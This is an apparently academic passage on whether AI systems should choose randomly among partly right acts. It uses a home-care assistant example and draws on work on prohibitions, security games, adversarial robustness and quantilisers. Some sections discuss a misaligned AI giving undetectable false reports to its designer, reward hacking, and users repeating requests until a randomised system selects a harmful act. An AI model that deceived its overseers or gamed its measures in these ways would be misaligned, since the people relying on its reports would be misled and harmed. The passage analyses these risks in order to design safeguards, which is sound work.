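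Goodman's main example is an employer who wants hiring software to treat men and women fairly. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some conflict. For instance, software usually cannot give equally accurate probability estimates for both sexes and also give comparable groups of men and women the same average score. Goodman holds that some of these definitions are on a par, so the employer has to commit to one. He writes that leaving that commitment to an AI system is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

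A random draw between the definitions would look much like drifting. However, Goodman's argument doesn't show that a person must decide each case. He accepts that once people have committed to a definition, software can apply it to thousands of applicants. By the same reasoning, a care company could commit to a policy on confidences and let its assistants follow it. The policy could even be a lottery, provided that somebody took responsibility for the probabilities.

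Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that people should keep the decisions in which the values at stake lack a common scale. He doesn't use importance as the test, because software already makes important decisions when it trades stocks and drives cars. A person who chooses between accountancy and music is deciding who to be, and someone who hands over that choice gives up part of their life story.

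The hard choice is the user's, since the conflict between health and privacy arises in the user's life, and the user has already said that nobody should know. Goodman's and Kozlovski's arguments therefore support returning to the user, perhaps with a clear account of what the missed doses could do. They give little support to consulting the nurse. Asking the nurse what to do about this user is itself act B, since it breaks the confidence. An assistant that needs outside advice would have to describe the case to someone who can't identify the user.

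### What uncertain objectives add

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, offers a mathematical reason for systems not to be sure of their objectives. He starts from results in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them uses four principles that many people find plausible:

- Take a group of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
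- If we add enough such people, levelling everyone to the same low but positive welfare does not make things worse either.
- Making everyone in that equal group slightly happier makes things better.
- Some group of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.

If we start from the happy group in the last principle, the other three imply, step by step, that a huge population with poor lives is better. This contradicts the last principle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four. A system with a scalar objective therefore has to violate at least one.

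Eckersley proposes an uncertain objective instead, which can take two forms. In one, the system may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must then leave at least two of the comparisons in such a circle unranked. If it left only one unranked, the other three would together imply a ranking for that pair, and the remaining principle forbids that ranking.

In the other form, the system assigns a probability to each answer, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. For a circle of *n* principles, at least one probability of violation must be 1/*n* or more.

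These theorems show how much uncertainty the principles require, but not how to act on it. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking for supervision and choosing randomly, and says that none is ideal. If the system has probabilities for which act is best, he suggests either of two rules. It could make a weighted random choice among the acts that are sufficiently likely to be best. Or, if supervision is available, it could take the act most likely to be best when that act leads by some margin, and otherwise ask.

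Suppose the home-care assistant gives A a 55 per cent chance of being the best act, B 42 per cent and C 3 per cent. If the draw leaves out acts below 10 per cent, the assistant does A about 57 per cent of the time and B about 43 per cent. Under the other rule, the assistant asks a person unless the leading act is ahead by a required margin. A leads by 13 points, so the assistant asks if the margin is 20 points and does A if it is 10. An assistant with the same uncertain objective could draw, ask or always take the act most likely to be best.

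Eckersley's argument for the draw is that its violations will not always favour the same objectives, but a fixed schedule would achieve that too. He is also cautious about supervision, because people overlook principles and can approve a series of steps that leads to a bad result. In the population example, a supervisor who considered the steps one at a time might approve each of them and end up replacing the happy group with one she would have rejected at the start.

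He also hopes for a larger benefit, based on two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and neither is a reason to prefer drawing an act at random to asking a person.

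### Absolute prohibitions

Locking the doors until the user takes the pills (D) seems to call for a simpler treatment. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems never to perform certain acts, whatever good might come of them. Barrington argues that an AI that wants to kill millions of people might have correctly concluded that this is for the best, but is far more likely to have faulty goals.

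The same reasoning applies to D. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would want the assistant to imprison its user, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault makes it choose to. If it does choose to, the odds are about a thousand to one that it is faulty. This should help a gradualist who struggles to explain why D's degree of rightness is exactly 0, because the prohibition applies whether the degree is 0 or 0.05.

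Barrington thinks it would be unsafe for the designer to try to get the same result by adjusting what the assistant believes. An assistant taught that locked doors damage people's health would not imprison anyone, but it might leave the front door open at night. Capable systems draw conclusions from false beliefs, and may discover that they are false.

The harder problem for prohibitions is risk. A rule against only those acts that are certain to kill would permit an act that is 90 per cent likely to kill, while a rule against any risk of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket. Barrington proposes multiplying the value of each possible violation by its probability, adding up the results and rounding the total. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the system rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1 per cent risk of killing one person is −0.01, which rounds to 0, so the ordinary benefits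 can justify it. A 10 per cent risk stays at −0.1. A tiny risk also still counts after rounding if enough people could die, since a 1 per cent risk of killing a thousand people comes to −10. The system compares acts by these rounded totals first and uses expected value only to break ties.

Small risks can add up. If a hundred separate acts each have a 1 per cent risk of killing someone, each risk rounds to 0, but the chance that at least one act kills someone is 63 per cent. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks. For ten thousand assistants, this would require a shared record of the risks they have all taken.

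His rule also has a strange consequence, which he illustrates with a revolver. Ronnie is aiming at Amber, and one of the gun's 100 chambers holds a bullet. If that chamber is next, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it is not, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew that the bullet was next, the prohibition on killing would stop him. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to fire. But he doesn't know, so his risk of killing her is 1 per cent, which the rule rounds to 0, and he should therefore fire because of the many lives at stake.

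Barrington accepts this, because an absolutist does not judge acts by their outcomes alone. The result is awkward for design, though, because checking the chamber would always stop Ronnie from firing, which gives him a reason not to check. An assistant built this way could have a reason not to find out how dangerous its own actions are.

Barrington suggests building such a system by training one component to propose acts and another to veto those that carry unacceptable risks. Designers could instead penalise a single system for taking such risks even when they turn out well, for instance when a headache pill with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient cures him. Either way, the prohibition needs precise wording, because an assistant forbidden to lock the doors might still keep the user inside by hiding their shoes.

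### Prohibitions that depend on context

Many prohibitions hold only in some circumstances. Telling the daughter about the pills is a breach of confidence if the user objects, but not if the user has asked her to help with the medication. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a system should first work out which objectives and constraints apply in its situation. It should then remove every act that violates a constraint, however helpful, and choose the remaining act that scores highest on softer objectives, such as helpfulness or style.

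The paper gives a short proof that a weighted sum can't respond to differences in context that its scores leave out. Suppose that telling the daughter has the same health and privacy scores in two homes, and that reminding the user also scores the same in both. A weighted sum must then rank the two acts the same way in both homes, even if only one of the users has given consent. The paper notes that scoring can work once the system represents the missing facts, in this case consent. It is difficult to know which facts to include.

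Their proposal also treats asking, refusing and escalating as acts in their own right. If the constraints remove every ordinary act, or if the system can't tell which constraints apply, it can still ask. This fills a gap in the inclusive random rule, which gives no answer when every available act is entirely wrong.

Zhou and colleagues describe a framework but have not tested a finished algorithm. They warn that broad constraints will make a system refuse harmless requests, that a mistake about the context can switch off a constraint that should apply, and that the numerical scores should not be trusted too much. Their last step is to maximise, so the proposal supports prohibitions but not probabilistic choice.

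### A combined rule for the home-care assistant

A designer could combine all these ideas:

1. Remove every forbidden act, and every act whose risk of violating a prohibition is too high.
2. If the stakes are high, refer the choice to a person.
3. Otherwise, draw among the acts that remain, with chances in proportion to their degrees of rightness.

Step 1 removes D. This changes nothing under the proportional rule, but it stops softmax from giving an entirely wrong act a chance of being chosen.

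Step 2 exists because referring every choice would require a large staff. If ten thousand assistants each referred one choice a day, and each choice took ten minutes to review, the operator would need about 208 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewers with such a long queue may also start approving whatever the assistant suggests. If only one choice in fifty were serious enough to refer, four or five reviewers could handle them and would have time to think.

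Kozlovski would object that the stakes don't make a choice hard. The rule is compatible with this if the stakes only decide which hard choices are worth a person's time. The assistant can handle skipped vitamins alone. If the user is skipping insulin, the assistant should first talk to the user again and then consult an on-call clinician without naming the user. While it waits, it should keep the user's secret unless there is an emergency, since it can still tell the nurse later but can't undo a disclosure.

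Suppose that 800 of 10,000 cases of skipped medication involve drugs this dangerous. The assistants refer those and draw in the other 9,200. If the original degrees still hold, they remind the user in 4,600 cases, tell the nurse in 3,680 and tell the daughter in 920. Without referral, they would have told the daughter in 1,000 cases, so step 2 only slightly reduces the outcome that critics of the draw find hardest to accept. Preventing that outcome requires another prohibition, such as one against telling people with no medical role unless the user consents. The draw would then be between reminding the user (A) and telling the nurse (B), with chances of 55.6 and 44.4 per cent.

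A maximiser would ask why the assistant still uses a random draw. All the protection in the combined rule comes from its first two steps, so always doing A would satisfy the same prohibitions and refer the same cases, with an average degree of rightness of 0.75 instead of 0.68.

A gradualist who accepts the rule has to give up Peterson's aim that every objective keep some influence over what the agent does, because a prohibition can remove an act that an objective favours, leaving that objective no chance through that act. The gradualist also needs a measure of how much is at stake, which degrees of rightness don't provide. Telling the nurse could be right to degree 0.6 whether the worst outcome is a headache or a coma. The cut-offs for risk and for referral are moral judgements expressed as numbers, much like the weights in a scalar objective.

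Referral also conflicts with Peterson's own criterion, under which a partly right act is permissible only if the agent chooses it at random. A clinician who thinks carefully about the insulin case and decides to tell the nurse acts impermissibly by that criterion, because she did not choose at random, while an assistant that reached the same decision by a suitable random draw would not. To accept the combined rule, a gradualist has to drop the "only if" or extend to clinicians the exception Peterson makes for judges.

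## Whether chance protects against an opponent

Burglars and fare dodgers adapt to the rule an agent follows, so an agent can lose to them by being predictable. Most of the objections to random choice discussed so far assume that nobody adapts in this way.

Icard gives the example of a penalty kick. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to avoid that side. If the kicker has gone right three times, the goalkeeper may expect right again. The kicker may foresee this and go left, the goalkeeper may foresee that too, and this reasoning can continue without end. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player chooses left or right with equal probability. A kicker who decides by tossing a coin may still miss, but the goalkeeper cannot predict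 the side better than chance.

A Bayesian would reply that the kicker should estimate what the goalkeeper will do and respond to that. If the goalkeeper probably dives right, the kicker should go left every time. This is good advice for someone with a reliable estimate, but it fails if the opponent learns the kicker's probabilities first, because the opponent's choice then depends on them. Icard says that against such an opponent in a game like rock-paper-scissors, the more random your strategy is, the better you can expect to do. But most acts, unlike rock, paper and scissors, are not interchangeable.

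### Guarding three sites

Suppose a guard can protect one of three sites, worth 4, 1 and 1. An attacker knows how likely the guard is to be at each site, but not where the guard is today. The attacker chooses one site and destroys it unless the guard is there, so the expected loss is the site's value multiplied by the chance that the guard is elsewhere.

If the guard always protects the first site, the attacker destroys one of the others, and the loss is 1. To do better, the guard has to visit the small sites sometimes, but not so often that the first site becomes the better target. The best mix makes all three attacks equally costly. If we call this common loss *L*, the guard must be absent from the first site with probability *L*/4 and from each small site with probability *L*. The guard is always absent from exactly two sites, so these probabilities add up to 2:

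*L*/4 + *L* + *L* = 2, so *L* = 8/9, or about 0.89

The guard therefore protects the first site with probability 1 − 2/9 = 7/9 and each of the others with probability 1/9. No other mix does better, because a lower loss would require more protection at all three sites.

Now suppose that protecting a site is right to a degree proportional to its value, say 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The proportional rule sends the guard to the first site with probability 4/6 and to each of the others with probability 1/6. The attacker then chooses the first site, and the expected loss is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, which is worse than the loss without chance.

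| How the guard chooses | Chances of protecting each site (%) | Loss if the attacker chooses the first site | Loss if the attacker chooses a small site | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first site | 100, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal chances | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| In proportion to value | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Best mix | 77.8, 11.1, 11.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

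The best mix need not be an inclusive random rule. If the sites are worth 4, 1 and 0.5, the guard should protect them with probabilities of 80, 20 and 0 per cent. An attack on either of the first two then causes an average loss of 0.8, while an attack on the third causes a loss of only 0.5, so time spent guarding the third is wasted. An inclusive rule would still give the third site some chance, because protecting it has some value.

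Softmax can do better than the proportional rule. For sites worth 4, 1 and 1, it produces the best mix at a temperature of about 1.54, but at a temperature of 3 the worst-case loss is 1.70. For sites worth 4, 3 and 2, no temperature produces the best mix, which is about 54, 38 and 8 per cent. In that mix, the first chance is 1.4 times the second and the second is five times the third. Softmax always makes these two ratios equal when the values are evenly spaced, as they are here.

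Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its choices varied. For a single choice, this leads to softmax with expected reward as the score. The training makes the agent harder to predict, but rewards alone don't determine which mix of choices would leave an attacker without a good target.

A guard who uses the best mix also avoids the problem Zollman raises, of wanting to draw again. If the attacker chooses the three original sites with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, protecting any one of them prevents an expected loss of 4/9. A guard who draws a small site therefore has no reason to draw again, unlike the home-care assistant when it draws C (telling the daughter).

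The benefit of randomizing depends on the attacker adapting. If the danger is instead a fire equally likely to start at any of the three sites, always protecting the first site gives an expected loss of 0.67, while the 7/9 mix gives 0.89.

The home-care assistant may not have an opponent. The user might skip more pills if the assistant always kept the secret, in which case some chance of a call to the nurse would deter them. If skipping is worth 1 to the user and a call is worth −5, any chance above 20 per cent is enough. At the proportional rule's 40 per cent, the assistant would break twice as many confidences as necessary, and a user who expected this might stop telling it anything. The right chance depends on what the user wants and fears, which degrees of rightness don't measure.

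### Random patrols in practice

Security agencies have used this reasoning since 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomises checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes it as probably the first use of game theory to advise on day-to-day security. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar scheduler, IRIS, in 2009, and the Coast Guard used another, PROTECT, for patrols in ports such as Boston and New York. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) adds PAWS, a system for protecting wildlife from poachers in Uganda, and fare inspections on the Los Angeles metro.

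The measured results are modest. *AI for Social Impact* reports that the airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after ARMOR's introduction, and that their own evaluations led them to keep it for the next ten years. This doesn't show that ARMOR prevented any attacks, which are too rare to count, or separate the effect of randomness from that of putting patrols in better places. Fare dodging is common enough to measure, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes TRUSTS, the system for fare inspections, as the only one of these systems that researchers had truly evaluated in the field.

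These programs treat security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to its probabilities and the other sees them before acting. The usual assumption is that the attacker responds perfectly. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) noted legitimate doubts about whether the Stackelberg model fits every case, since an attacker may not have watched long enough to learn the probabilities.

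Another weakness is that the best mix often leaves the attacker indifferent between targets. Analysts usually assume that the attacker then picks the one that hurts the guard less. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) dropped that assumption and proved that, for almost all possible payoffs, the guard's best commitment either involves no randomness or is unstable, meaning that the attacker has another reply that is equally good for the attacker but worse for the guard.

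Suppose, for example, that a guard has two sites to protect and loses 4 if the first is destroyed and 1 if the second is, while the attacker gains 1 from destroying either. If the guard protects each site half the time, the attacker is indifferent between them, but the guard's expected loss is 2 from an attack on the first and only 0.5 from an attack on the second. Protecting the first site 51 per cent of the time gives the attacker a reason to prefer the second, and the guard's expected loss is then 0.51. But the attacker's chances of success are now 49 per cent at the first site and 51 per cent at the second, so a careless attacker could easily choose the first anyway. If the guard protects the first site 60 per cent of the time, the difference is easier to notice, but the guard's expected loss rises to 0.6.

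The original three-site game doesn't have this problem, because the attacker gains exactly what the guard loses. Bulinski and colleagues note that all such zero-sum games are stable. But few people who try to influence an AI system want the exact opposite of what its designer wants, so a designer who randomises against them usually needs to know their aims and leave a margin for their mistakes.

### Applicants who adapt to a rule

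When software helps decide who gets a loan or a university place, its opponents are the applicants, who may alter their applications to satisfy the rule if they know it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares using a single published classifier with drawing a classifier at random according to published probabilities.

The best random mix of classifiers is never less accurate than the best single classifier, because a mix can give one classifier all the probability. The best mix is strictly more accurate when the best single classifier still makes mistakes after people adapt to it, and there are at least two equally good classifiers for which no single response is the best reply to all of them.

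For example, suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and that a lender can use either of two tests. Faking the evidence for one test costs 0.6. If the lender always uses the same test, faking gains the applicant 0.4. If the lender tosses a fair coin to choose the test after receiving the application, faking the evidence for one test succeeds half the time and loses the applicant 0.1 on average. Faking the evidence for both loses 0.2.

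The probabilities matter here as much as they do for the guard. If the lender thinks one test is better and uses it 75 per cent of the time, faking that test becomes profitable again, with an average gain of 0.15. To remove the incentive, the lender must use each test no more than 60 per cent of the time. That limit depends on the cost of faking, not on the quality of the tests. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the best mix.

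A good random mix works even if everyone knows the probabilities. A lender could instead keep the rule secret, but Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues in which secrecy, under certain assumptions, made decisions considerably less accurate.

### Image classifiers under attack

Attackers can make small changes to a picture that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Under a strong attack on a standard set of small images, their randomised method labelled 55 per cent correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a classifier trained on attacked images. The two defences differ in more than the random draw, so the 13-point gain doesn't show how much the draw contributed.

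Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They took three defences that add random noise to an image before classifying it, and made a fixed version of each by using the same noise every time. For two of the defences, the fixed version was about as robust as the random one. For the third, the fixed version labelled 67 per cent of images correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the random one. Alternating between two noise patterns raised the figure to 83 per cent, and a fixed cycle of three patterns matched the random version.

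One of the three, randomised smoothing, uses random noise but does not pick its answer at random. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines an ideal version that returns the most probable class. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this turns probabilities under noise into a deterministic guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer.

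If the home-care assistant worked this way, it would make many draws with chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent and do whichever act came up most often. With a thousand draws, it would choose A, reminding the user, more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The success of smoothing therefore does not support acting on a single draw.

### An AI whose aims are unknown

The opponent might also be the AI system itself. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's objective matches the designer's or is its exact opposite. The AI advises on which patients need a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't.

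Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, and that the designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, the designer treats that group, and the average payoff is 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI could claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6.

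The paper's main remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 30 per cent need treatment and the AI's information singles out only 10 per cent of patients, the payoff ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

An appendix considers a designer who randomises when the AI's report makes treating and not treating look equally good. Neither kind of AI can exploit the draw, because the draw doesn't depend on anything the AI does, but it weakens both kinds equally. A fair coin would turn a range of −0.1 to 0.1 into −0.05 to 0.05, which the designer could also achieve by letting the AI affect half as many patients. Fudenberg and Liang compare this to "blunting the AI's capabilities" and prove that some design without the coin always does at least as well in both the best case and the worst.

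Randomising how much information to give the AI can achieve more. When 40 per cent of patients need treatment, the generous design above scores −0.6 in the worst case and 0.4 in the best, and a cautious one comes arbitrarily close to −0.2 and 0.2. A coin toss between them averages −0.4 in the worst case and 0.3 in the best. By the paper's formulas, any fixed design that reaches 0.3 in the best case scores −0.5 or lower in the worst. Randomising therefore helps a designer who has to limit the average worst case, but one who weighs the two cases by how likely each kind of AI is can always do as well with one of the two fixed designs.

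In both uses, the designer controls the draw. An assistant that estimates the degrees of rightness of its own acts also controls the chance of choosing each one, so a misaligned assistant could give an act any chance.

### Asking again

If the assistant makes a new draw every month, the daughter will probably hear about the pills within a year. She can speed this up by asking every evening whether anything is wrong. If each question triggers a new draw with a 10 per cent chance of telling her, the chance that she has found out passes 90 per cent on the 22nd evening, since 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.902. She doesn't need to deceive the assistant or know anything about how it works. An assistant that always did A would give her the same answer every evening.

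Even a very unlikely act will probably be chosen at least once if someone can ask often enough. Softmax at a temperature of 0.1 gives D, locking the doors, a chance of about 0.05 per cent. Over about 5,100 independent draws, the assistant would have a 90 per cent chance of selecting D at least once. Few people would ask that often by hand, but they could use software to repeat the request.

An opponent can repeat the same input until a randomised classifier gets it wrong. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a classifier is right with probability *p* on each new draw, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *pᴺ*. At 90 per cent, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 35 per cent. If the classifier fixes its noise in advance, repeating the same input has no effect, because the answer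 never changes.

The assistant can do the same by making one draw for each case, as it would have to for monthly choices. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports a similar remedy for classifiers. It fixes several random draws in advance and takes a majority vote. It proves that, with enough draws, the resulting classifier is very likely to be about as robust as the random one. It also favors fixed draws because, in critical decisions, the same input should always get the same answer, whether or not there is an attacker.

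Storing the random number is better than storing the act. Suppose the number for this user is 0.37, which selects A because A covers the interval from 0 to 0.5. If the doctor later prescribes a more dangerous drug, the assistant should recalculate the chances, but it can keep the number. The number would still select A if A's chance fell to 45 per cent, but not if it fell to 30. The assistant can then respond to real changes without giving anyone a new draw for rewording a question.

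Each case also needs its own random number. If ten thousand assistants shared one, anyone who learned what one of them did would know what all of them would do in the same situation. The operator must also be unable to choose the number or secretly replace it, which requires some proof that the draw was fair.

Drawing once per case works only if the assistant can tell when two requests concern the same case. If the daughter asks about her parent's pills on Monday and her parent's health on Tuesday, a program that compares only the wording might treat these as separate cases and draw twice.

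### Adding near-copies of an act

The proportional rule has a similar weakness when someone else can add acts to the list. Suppose that another company's app connects to the assistant and offers ten ways of telling the daughter, such as a call, a text message or an email, each right to degree 0.15. The degrees now add up to 0.75 + 0.6 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.85, and the joint share of the ten variants is

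1.5 / 2.85 = 52.6 per cent

Telling the daughter is still right to degree 0.15, but its chance has risen from 10 to about 53 per cent, while the chance of A has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent. With 81 variants, the daughter would find out 90 per cent of the time. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the app's developers may just want to offer a choice of formats.

Equal chances are even more vulnerable, because the ten variants together would have an 83 per cent chance of being chosen. Under softmax at a temperature of 0.1, their combined chance also rises almost tenfold, but only from 0.2 to 2 per cent. Luce's choice axiom makes such an increase hard to avoid, because it requires the ratio between A's chance and each variant's chance to stay the same however many variants there are. Maximal lotteries, which don't satisfy the axiom, still give every variant a chance of zero in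 this example. A maximising rule is also unaffected, as long as the system doesn't overrate one of the variants.

The natural fix is to group similar acts. The assistant first draws a group, with chances based on the degree of the best act in each, and then draws an act from that group. If all ten variants are in one group, their combined chance returns to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent each.

The result of grouping depends on the test used to judge similarity. If the test groups seven of the ten variants as one act but leaves the other three separate, telling the daughter has a chance of about 31 per cent. A test that is too broad also changes the chances. Telling the nurse and telling the daughter both break the confidence, so the assistant might put them in one group, with a degree of 0.6. With a proportional draw at each stage, A would then have a chance of 55.6 per cent, telling the nurse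 35.6 and telling the daughter 8.9, instead of 50, 40 and 10.

Peterson and Gärdenfors's method of representing cases as points in a space might help, since acts that lie close together could count as one. But someone still has to decide how close they must be, and a series of small steps can connect very different acts. For example, a call to the daughter is much like a call to her brother, which is much like a call to a neighbour. A simpler approach would be for the designer to fix the list of acts in advance and let nobody else add to it, but the assistant could not then use any option the designer had not thought of.

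## What happens when the measured degrees are wrong or gamed

Even with a fixed list of acts, the home-care assistant would have only measured degrees, which are its own estimates of how right each act is. These could be wrong because it has misjudged the drug or because somebody has misled it. Always doing the most right act gives the best average if the degrees are correct, but if they may be wrong, the act that looks most right may just be the one with the largest error.

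### Why the top score is often an error

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimises for it. One reason is that choosing the highest-scoring act from a larger set can make an overrated act more likely to win, even if the measure is just as accurate as before. Suppose that an assistant correctly scores 99 acts in every 100 at 0.5, but overrates the other one at 0.9. If it picked an act at random, it would pick an overrated one 1 per cent of the time. If it takes the highest-scoring of ten acts, the chance is about 10 per cent. With a hundred acts it is 63 per cent, and with a thousand it is almost certain.

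Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

The top-scoring act can still be the best bet despite the winner's curse. Suppose that true degrees and errors both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top act's lead over the mean is then error, so an act that scores 0.4 above the mean is only about 0.2 better than the mean, but it is still the best bet. Maximising does real damage when the highest scores have the largest errors, which can happen when designers tested the measure only on ordinary acts and the search has found a strange one. Zhou and colleagues therefore want designers to treat every metric as fallible evidence, test it under unfamiliar conditions and revise it after failures.

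### One large error and a thousand small ones

Suppose that a fault leads the assistant to measure D, locking the doors, at 0.9 instead of 0. D now has the highest score, so a maximising rule always selects it. Under the proportional rule, the measured degrees add up to 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.9 = 2.4, and the chance of D is

0.9 / 2.4 = 37.5 per cent

Choosing by chance prevents more than half of the harm, but if all ten thousand assistants had this fault, they would still imprison about 3,750 users. Softmax at a temperature of 0.1 does worse, with a 78.5 per cent chance of imprisonment, because it favours the highest score more strongly.

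Now suppose that the assistant measures D correctly but can also think of 1,000 other acts, all entirely wrong, and measures each of them at 0.01. A maximising rule is unaffected and still does A, reminding the user. Under the proportional rule, the wrong acts contribute 10 to a total of 11.5, so the assistant does one of them

10 / 11.5 = 87 per cent of the time

A system that composes its own plans can easily come up with a thousand bad ones without anyone adding them from outside, and few measures would be accurate to within 0.01. Degrees of rightness can't go below 0, so any error about an entirely wrong act is an overestimate, and these errors can't cancel out. Even if the assistant measured each of the thousand at only 0.001, it would do one of them 40 per cent of the time.

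Softmax has this problem even without measurement errors, because it gives some chance to an act that scores 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the thousand acts have a combined chance of 31 per cent when the assistant correctly measures each at 0, and 33 per cent when it wrongly measures each at 0.01.

The maximising rule is vulnerable to a single large overestimate, while the proportional rule is vulnerable to many small ones. The small errors are probably more worrying for a system with an open-ended list of acts, because they can occur without anything going badly wrong.

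### Cutting off the tail

The obvious repair is a minimum threshold. If the assistant ignores every act that it measures below 0.05, the thousand wrong acts drop out, and the chances of A, B (telling the nurse) and C (telling the daughter) return to 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The threshold does not exclude D, because the assistant wrongly measures it at 0.9. A designer could forbid D by name, but only if they foresaw that error.

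The threshold also has to lie above nearly all the errors. If ten of the thousand wrong acts score 0.06, they pass the threshold and together have a 29 per cent chance of being chosen. Raising the threshold to 0.2 would remove them, but it would also remove C, so the rule would no longer be inclusive. A gradualist who adopts a threshold accepts this loss in some cases to avoid a larger one in others.

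Something similar happens each time a language model produces a word. The model gives a probability to every item in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments, and most of them would make no sense as the next item. Suppose that the senseless ones have a combined probability of only 1 per cent. In an answer of 200 items, the chance of drawing at least one of them is still 87 per cent. Developers therefore often truncate the distribution before the draw. Three common methods are:

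- top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable items
- top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable items until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 per cent
- min-p sampling, which keeps items that are at least a certain fraction as probable as the top one

These methods give very different results for the assistant with a thousand wrong acts. Top-k works if the designer happens to keep three acts. Top-p at 90 per cent fails because A, B and C have a combined chance of only 13 per cent, so the method must also keep 885 wrong acts to reach 90. The assistant then does a wrong act 86 per cent of the time, hardly less than before. Min-p at one tenth removes every act with a measured degree below 0.075, leaving only A, B and C.

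Truncation works well for text because the senseless words usually have little total probability. But it removes improbable words whether or not they are wrong, so a harmful sentence made of likely words passes all three tests. D would also pass them at 0.9.

### Quantilisers

Eckersley describes his weighted draw among the acts that are sufficiently likely to be best as a "quantilized" rule. He justifies the cut-off on the safety ground that some acts may be too costly or dangerous to try as experiments. The original quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, has an additional feature that limits large errors as well as small ones.

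A quantiliser needs a reference policy, meaning a set of probabilities for acts that the designer already trusts. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting acts by how likely a human is to perform them. Suppose that experienced carers in the assistant's position would do A 60 per cent of the time, B 35, C 4.8 and D 0.1, and that the thousand other wrong acts share the last 0.1 per cent equally. With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser works as follows:

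1. It ranks the acts by measured degree. If D wrongly scores 0.9, the order is D, A, B, C, then the rest.
2. It goes down the list until the acts it has passed have a combined reference probability of *q*. D supplies 0.1 percentage points and A supplies the other 9.9. The rest of A's 60 points don't count.
3. It divides these shares by *q* and draws an act. D has a chance of 1 per cent and A has 99.

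The assistant therefore locks the doors in 1 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent under the maximising rule and 37.5 per cent under the proportional rule. The thousand small errors do no harm, because those acts rank below C and the quantiliser never selects acts ranked that low.

The general bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let *γ*(*a*) be the reference probability of an act *a*, *Q*(*a*) the quantiliser's probability, and *c*(*a*) the harm that the act would do, which is never negative. An act contributes at most its full reference probability in step 2, and step 3 divides this by *q*, so

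*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*) / *q*

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all acts gives

sum of *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of *γ*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the reference policy, which is ten times for *q* = 0.1 and a hundred times for *q* = 0.01. The derivation doesn't use the measured degrees, so the bound holds however wrong they are, even if someone has manipulated them.

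MIRI reports that quantilising is also the best strategy among those that offer this protection. To guarantee the bound for every possible pattern of harm, a rule must not give any act more than 1/*q* times its reference probability, because all of the harm might come from that act. Within this limit, a quantiliser achieves the highest average score by giving the highest-scoring acts as much probability as it can.

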